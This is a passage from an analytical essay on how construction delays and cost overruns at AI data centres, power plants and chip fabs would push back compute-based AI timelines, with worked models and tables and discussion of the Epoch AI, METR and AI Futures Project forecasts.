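Each manager would be likely to finish on time, but the campus would be late about two times in three. A forecast that covered only the data halls would miss most of the risk.

An average of the three overruns would also be misleading. When a building mixes standard and non-standard elements that can't be physically separated, the Treasury weights the percentages by cost. Dedicated generation is only about $2 billion of the $17 billion construction cost in Hunt Ryan's figures. If the halls overrun by 4% and the power plant by 54%, the Treasury's figure for equipment and development projects, the weighted average is 10%, which gives a forecast of 26 months. But the halls can't run chips without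 power, so a campus that relies on the plant would open after 37 months.

The parts of an AI campus are rarely independent. Electricians do 30 to 40% of the labour on a data center, according to Bontigui and colleagues, who expect a shortage of electricians to begin in 2027. That shortage could delay both a data hall and an on-site power plant. A late change to a chip can delay the chips and force engineers to redesign the cooling.

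A simple model shows the effect. Let q be the chance of a shared problem that delays all three parts, and keep each part's overall chance of being on time at 70%:

- chance that all three are on time = 0.7³ ÷ (1 − q)²

| Chance of a shared problem | All three on time | All three late |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 3% |
| 10% | 42% | 11% |
| 20% | 54% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |

A single campus is more likely to open on time if delays to its parts are correlated. One late part is enough to delay the whole campus, so it opens late less often when those delays tend to happen together. A problem shared by many campuses is still the greater danger to total capacity.

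Opening in phases changes the answer again. Suppose the campus has eight equal buildings, each with its own deadline, and halls, power and chips each still have a 70% chance of being on time. The result depends on whether the buildings have separate power supplies or all wait for the same substation:

| | Separate power supplies | One shared supply |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of capacity on time | 34% | 34% |
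| At least one building on time | 97% | 70% |
| All eight buildings on time | 0.02% | 0.2% |

With separate supplies, at least one building almost always opens on schedule and at least one almost always opens late, so the owner can announce an on-time opening while a critic calls the campus late. The share of capacity on time is therefore a more useful measure. If each late building is six months late, the average delay across the capacity is about four months, compared with six if no building could open until all eight were ready. Buildings on one site share crews and suppliers, so their delays are less independent than the table assumes.

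### Three projects and their classes

The classes below seem the most suitable for three common cases. The ranges are rough judgements from a handful of projects, not percentiles.

| Project | Best class | Overrun | Plan | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced builder with a firm grid connection | Repeated buildings, with Abilene as a cautious case | 5% to 21% | 24 months | 25 to 29 months |
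| New developer with on-site gas | Power plants and campuses by new developers | 43% to 83% | 24 months | 34 to 44 months |
| New fab with customers waiting | The builder's own recent fabs | 0% to 30% | 36 months | 36 to 47 months |

An experienced builder's project belongs in the building class only if the builder has built that design before. Even experienced builders can still finish late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that QTS, a large developer, had announced nearly five gigawatts of projects since January 2024. About a quarter of that capacity was still under construction after its promised completion date of the end of 2025. QTS is unusually open about its schedules, so less transparent rivals may do no better.

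The grid connection needs its own forecast. If the utility has signed an agreement and only has to finish a substation, the best evidence is the utility's record on similar substations. If the request is still in the queue, where the wait can last five years or more, the 24-month plan isn't credible.

For a new developer with on-site gas, the power plant will probably determine when the campus is ready. Rinnovabili, an Italian news site, reports that Sovacool and Ryu found gas plants about as risky as hydrogen and carbon capture projects. Under the Swedish official's method, the Treasury's 20% for standard civil engineering, a class that includes some utility projects, gives a minimum of 29 months for the plant. A developer that has never built one, and hasn't secured its turbines or its pipeline, should expect to take considerably longer.

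The range in the table comes from Denton and New Jersey, where new developers overran by 43% to 83%. The upper end may be too high for a 24-month plan, because the New Jersey plan lasted only six months. But Project Jupiter, with a much longer plan, could overrun by more than 86%. On-site gas alone doesn't guarantee a large overrun, since Abilene also has a gas plant and overran by only about 21%.

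Forecasts for a new fab shouldn't be based on AI campuses, because a fab can't open hall by hall. Its builder has to finish the clean room and install a connected line of tools before volume production can start. TSMC's first Arizona fab overran its schedule by between zero and 30%. The Treasury would probably class a fab as a non-standard building, and its 39% schedule adjustment for that class would extend a three-year plan to 50 months. That is a sensible upper estimate for a company with less experience than TSMC. These figures apply only while customers are waiting. If demand disappears, as it did for Intel in Ohio, the delay depends on when the owner decides to resume, which can't be predicted from construction records.

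## How far would construction delays push back compute-based AI timelines?

Construction delays would probably push back AI forecasts centred on 2027 by five months at most, because most of the computing power those forecasts depend on is already running or being built. Forecasts for the 2030s could slip by years, but only if build times keep getting longer as projects grow; a one-off delay, even a long one, would matter much less.

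### How a compute-based timeline works

A compute-based timeline predicts when AI will reach some ability from the growth of the computing power used to train and run it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which compared the training of an AI with that of a human brain and arrived at a median date of 2050. The basic method has four steps:

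1. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI with the ability in question.
2. Project how fast the computing power for training will grow.
3. Convert better algorithms into extra computing power. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, it counts as a doubling. Hardware and algorithms together give "effective compute".
4. Find the date when effective compute reaches the requirement.

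As a formula:

- years to wait = ln(required ÷ current effective compute) ÷ (ln(yearly growth in computing power) + ln(yearly algorithmic progress))

Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times today's effective compute. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold, reaching it takes 3.2 years. With no algorithmic progress, it would take 7.5 years.

Later models, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept Cotra's method for setting the requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over AI research. Construction delays affect the second step in all these models and can also slow the third if researchers need new chips to test their ideas.

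### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI publishes the trends that most of these forecasts draw on. The chip sales figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the total from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the single-site records from Epoch AI's overview of its data center research.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
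|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest site, since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Power capacity of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3 times |

The total's average growth rate is higher than the recent growth rate of chip sales because the average goes back to 2022 and includes a surge in sales in 2023. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total will settle at the same rate. It is already close, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the latest year.

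### What a delay does to exponential growth

Suppose developers plan to add 100 gigawatts of capacity this year, and their planned additions grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, so they planned 40 gigawatts for last year. If every project opens a year late, the 40 gigawatts planned for last year open this year instead. Each level of capacity arrives a year later than planned, but the growth rate is unchanged.

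If only half of the capacity is a year late, this year's additions are 50 gigawatts on time plus 20 left over from last year, or 70% of the plan. The time shift is the time that growth takes to make up the shortfall:

- shift in years = ln(1 ÷ share of the plan that opens) ÷ ln(2.5)

| What goes wrong | Additions as a share of the plan | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| All capacity is a year late | 40% | 12 months |
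| Half of it is a year late | 70% | 4.7 months |
| Half of it is six months late | 82% | 2.7 months |
| A quarter is never built | 75% | 3.8 months |

If a quarter of all planned capacity went unbuilt every year, total capacity would be less than four months behind plan. This assumes that nothing replaces the unbuilt projects, so the delay would be shorter if their equipment went to other sites.

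When capacity is planned to grow faster, the same construction delays leave a larger shortfall but set the timeline back by less. If capacity is planned to grow 3.3-fold a year and half of each year's additions arrive a year late, additions fall to 65% of the plan and total capacity runs 4.3 months behind schedule.

Delays concentrated in one country could still have a large effect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If all American capacity were a year late and everything else opened on time, additions would fall to 57% of the plan, a shift of 7.4 months.

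These delays don't change the long-run growth rate, because each stays the same length from year to year. Growth slows only while delays are getting longer. Suppose the delay between a chip's sale and its first use lengthens from three months to six over one year. Chip sales still grow by a factor of 2.5 that year, but the capacity in use grows only as much as sales did in nine months, or by a factor of 2.0. If the delay then stays at six months, capacity in use again grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

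### Counting the same delay twice

Forecasters should check whether a forecast's growth rate already includes past delays before correcting for delay, or they may count it twice. Suppose half of all capacity has always opened a year late, so that capacity in every past year was 70% of plan. A trend fitted to finished capacity already includes that 30% shortfall. Reducing the trend by another 30% would put capacity at 49% of plan and double the shift in the timeline to 9.3 months.

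A trend in finished capacity already reflects past delays, so it should be corrected only for a change in delays. If the late share rose from 50% to 70%, capacity additions would fall from 70% to 58% of the plan. That is 17% below the old trend, or a further 2.5 months of delay.

A forecast that adds up announced projects needs the full correction for delays because it relies on promised dates. It may also need an adjustment in the opposite direction for sites missing from the list. In SynMax's test, the missing sites nearly made up for the late ones.

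Epoch AI's chip sales trend already reflects delays in building chip fabs, but not delays in building data center campuses, because a chip counts as sold even if it is waiting in a warehouse. Epoch's data on the largest site combine past records with projections, and only the projections need correcting for construction delays.

The forecasters may also have already allowed for slower compute growth. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with AI 2027, a scenario they had helped write. By their main measure, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would slow progress further before counting any help from AI. Adding a delay for slower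 compute growth to their forecast could therefore count the same slowdown twice.

### Epoch AI's lead-time model

The best-known argument that delays will lengthen is Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times. It counts lead time from the planning of a project to the deployment of the AI model that uses it, and estimates how the lead time grows with an AI company's investment in computing:

| Investment | What the company has to do | Lead time |
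|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new fab | 4 to 5 years |

Lead time rises by about four and a half years as investment grows from $30 million to $300 billion, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing equipment in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. The essay concludes that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

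Adding a year per tenfold increase doesn't by itself produce that date. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.82 tenfold steps, which adds 1.8 years and gives about 2032. The essay says that the delays accumulate but gives no formula. One rule that reproduces its date is to treat each 2.2-fold increase as a separate project that starts only when the previous one has finished:

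- number of 2.2-fold increases = ln(67) ÷ ln(2.2), or about 5.3
- extra lead time per increase = 0 at the start and 1.82 years at the end, or 0.91 years on average
- total delay = 5.3 × 0.91, or about 4.9 years

The essay also gives a different number for the same quantity. Near the end, it says that lead times might plausibly grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although its main estimate is a year. The choice matters a lot:

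| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | How it applies | Delay | $1 trillion cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | About 2030 |
| 1 year | Once | 1.8 years | About 2032 |
| 1 year | To every 2.2-fold increase | 4.9 years | About 2035 |
| 8 months | To every 2.2-fold increase | 3.2 years | About 2033 |
| 4 months | To every 2.2-fold increase | 1.6 years | About 2032 |

The 2035 date therefore depends on companies waiting for the results of one expansion before they commit to the next. Epoch expects them to wait because it thinks investors won't risk hundreds of billions of dollars without seeing returns from the last round. So far, developers have been less patient. Crusoe began the next phase of its Abilene campus months before the first two buildings were running, and several companies are building more than one huge campus at once. According to the essay itself, owners could also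 start on permits before they have funding. If expansions overlap, a date closer to 2032 is more likely.

Growth in 2026 is only a loose test. If the delays accumulate as above, growth in OpenAI's compute stock should have slowed from 2.2 to about 1.8 times a year by autumn 2026, and would slow to only 1.3 times a year by the time the stock reached $1 trillion. Worldwide chip sales, meanwhile, have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026 (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

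This apparent conflict with the model may not be real, because the model tracks one company's spending and the chip data track computing power worldwide. If a dollar bought 40% more computing power than a year earlier, 2.5-fold growth in computing power would mean 1.8-fold growth in spending, as the model predicts. If it bought only 15% more, spending would have grown 2.2-fold, with no slowdown. Evidence from individual projects counts somewhat against the model, since Meta's Hyperion, one of the essay's main examples, now looks likely to open about two years earlier than the essay expected.

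### From slower compute growth to later abilities

Less computing power delays AI abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how the two are related. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this relationship for the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI has a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

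Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the computing power available for experiments. If both computing power and the horizon have grown at constant rates, it follows that:

- growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of computing power

Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. When the researchers also let algorithmic progress depend on the number of staff, and kept staff growth unchanged, the horizon's growth rate fell by about 45% instead of 50%.

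They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that does month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the old trend implied. The delay is longer for the more reliable AI because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins. Both delays are far longer than those in the table above because the growth rate itself falls, so the gap from the old trend widens every year.

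To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in ability should come from computing power. A single slope on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers used their computing power. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long.

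The fit levelled off a little for the largest models. If that flattening is real, delays could be much longer: a version of the forecasting model with diminishing returns delays AI's ability to complete week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are too few to tell whether the flattening is real.

A bigger problem is the horizon's recent growth. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for newer models it has doubled about every 3.5 months, which is more than tenfold a year. At a slope of 0.45, effective compute would have to grow almost 190-fold a year to explain that. It seems more likely that new training methods have made the horizon grow faster for a given increase in computing power. If so, a ratio fitted to 2018–2025 is a poor guide to how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress today, although slower compute growth would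 still cause some delay.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, reaches a milder result. It adds a year of progress for new training methods, then allows for slower scaling. On this estimate, the performance that the old trend implied for 2030 would arrive between 2030 and 2032. That would be enough for month-long tasks at 50% reliability, but not at 80%.

### Algorithms, better chips and moving compute around

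Algorithmic progress can make up for much of a delay if it continues while the buildings are late. When all computing power is a year late, effective compute is lower by a factor of 2.5. The faster algorithms improve, the sooner they close that gap:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Delay to a given level of effective compute |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 1.9 times | 7.1 months |
| 3.5 times | 5.1 months |
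| 37 times | 2.4 months |

The 3.5 is Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate, and the 37 is the top of their 95% range, so the rate is very uncertain. The 1.9 comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, for which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains average about 1.9 times a year over the six years. The experiments cover only the first stage of training and leave out companies' secret methods, so the true rate is probably higher.

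The figures in every row but the first hold only if construction delays don't slow research. If researchers need new chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, then algorithmic progress is also a year late and the delay is back to 12 months. The actual delay is probably in between, because some improvements need large experiments and others mostly need good ideas or cleaner data.

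Construction delays set computing capacity back less when owners can install newer chips. The largest site's computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and its power by only 2.3, so each megawatt supports about 43% more computing every year. If every site opened a year late but with chips a year newer than planned, capacity would be 57% of plan, compared with 40% using the original chips, and the timeline would shift by 7.3 months instead of 12. Owners who have already bought their chips don't get this benefit.

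The gain may be larger for running AI agents than for training. Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But much of that gain comes with newer chips, so late deliveries would delay it too.

A company can also give training a larger share of its computing power. According to Epoch AI's essay, this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if the company's total grows only 2.2-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. If research computing grows 2.2-fold a year, that share would have to rise to 23% after one year and 52% after two to sustain fivefold growth in training compute, and it would exceed 100% in the third year.

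A company could also take computing power from customers, but this would be expensive. Suppose it planned to split its capacity equally between research and customers, and construction delays leave it with 70% of the planned total. To protect research completely, it would have to cut customers' share by 60%. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply, so the company would be turning customers away when they want more. It might still do this if it believes it is close to automating its own research.

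### What cost overruns do to capacity

Cost overruns delay computing power only if the owner can't or won't raise the budget. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the cost of a five-gigawatt campus at $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. If the $60 billion of construction runs 40% over budget, the campus costs $224 billion.

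An owner with a fixed budget of $200 billion who learns of the overrun early can build a campus 11% smaller, which is a shift of 1.5 months at growth of 2.5 times a year. An owner who learns of it late has already built the shell and must take the extra $24 billion out of the chip budget. That owner ends up with 17% fewer chips than planned, a shift of 2.5 months. Even if construction costs doubled, an owner who knew in time would lose only 3.4 months.

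Budgets are probably less flexible than they were. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth in spending depends more on borrowing. But in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, it judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power.

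### Forecasts centred on 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has some of the shortest timelines of any prominent forecaster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

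Extending recent trends gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the full model gives February 2027 when restricted to match METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research. A campus that opens in time to affect any of these dates must already be well under construction, because a large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and a gigawatt campus usually takes more than two years.

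Even an unusually bad year for construction would have a small effect. Suppose that from January 2027 half of all planned new capacity slips by a year, on top of the delays already in the trend:

- planned capacity in July 2027 = 1.58 times the January level
- actual capacity = 1 + half of 0.58, or 1.29 times the January level
- shortfall = 18%, or 2.7 months of growth in computing power

If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year despite construction delays, effective compute is only 1.1 months behind, and a forecast of July 2027 would move to August or September. By the end of 2027 the shortfall would be 30%, so a forecast for that date would slip by two to five months.

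These shifts are small compared with the forecasters' other uncertainties. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an earlier milestone than the superhuman researcher, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, his median had moved to November 2027.

The new evidence behind the November forecast also concerns research speed more than construction. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR judged that a change in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves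 out the supporting evidence. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

If AI is greatly speeding up research, progress depends less on new data centers, unless the automated researchers run short of chips for their experiments. In that case construction delays would matter more, because the researchers would produce ideas faster than they could test them.

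Data from OpenAI point to a similar acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots how well 13 of OpenAI's models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, nine months bring about as much improvement as five years would have at the old one. Chip sales didn't accelerate nearly that much, so new construction can't be the main cause.

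One explanation would make existing capacity more important, though. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong comment, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this reading, the fast decline is partly a one-off, and OpenAI's progress will again depend on how quickly new capacity opens once it has used up the backlog. The timing fits, but a few months of data aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from AI-driven research, and both may be true.

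### Forecasts for the 2030s

Construction delays matter more for forecasts that put transformative AI in the 2030s. The computing power would come from campuses that nobody has started building, using chips from fabs and electricity from power plants that don't exist yet. Most of the fabs now under way should reach full output by 2030, so later growth would need new ones. Among power plants, nuclear ones overrun their schedules by 64% on average.

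Suppose lead times lengthen enough to cut growth in computing power from 2.5 to 1.8 times a year from the end of 2028:

| Computing power compared with the end of 2026 | Date with steady growth | Date with slower growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Mid-2029 | Late 2029 | 3 months |
| 100 times | Early 2032 | Late 2033 | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 times | Mid-2034 | Mid-2037 | 3.1 years |

The same slowdown delays the first level by three months and the last by three years. Algorithmic progress would shorten the longer delays, but less reliably than it would shorten the delay from a single bad year, because a decade with fewer chips would also allow fewer experiments.

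Many forecasters put some probability on both periods. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each author gave a range for the automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
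| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Longer lead times would hardly change the dates in the first column and would move Lifland's median by months. They would mostly extend the later part of each range, which covers cases where AI needs far more computing power than the forecasters expect. Kokotajlo's range leaves little room for such cases, so fab and power plant delays would barely affect his forecast, but they would matter for Halstead's and Lifland's.
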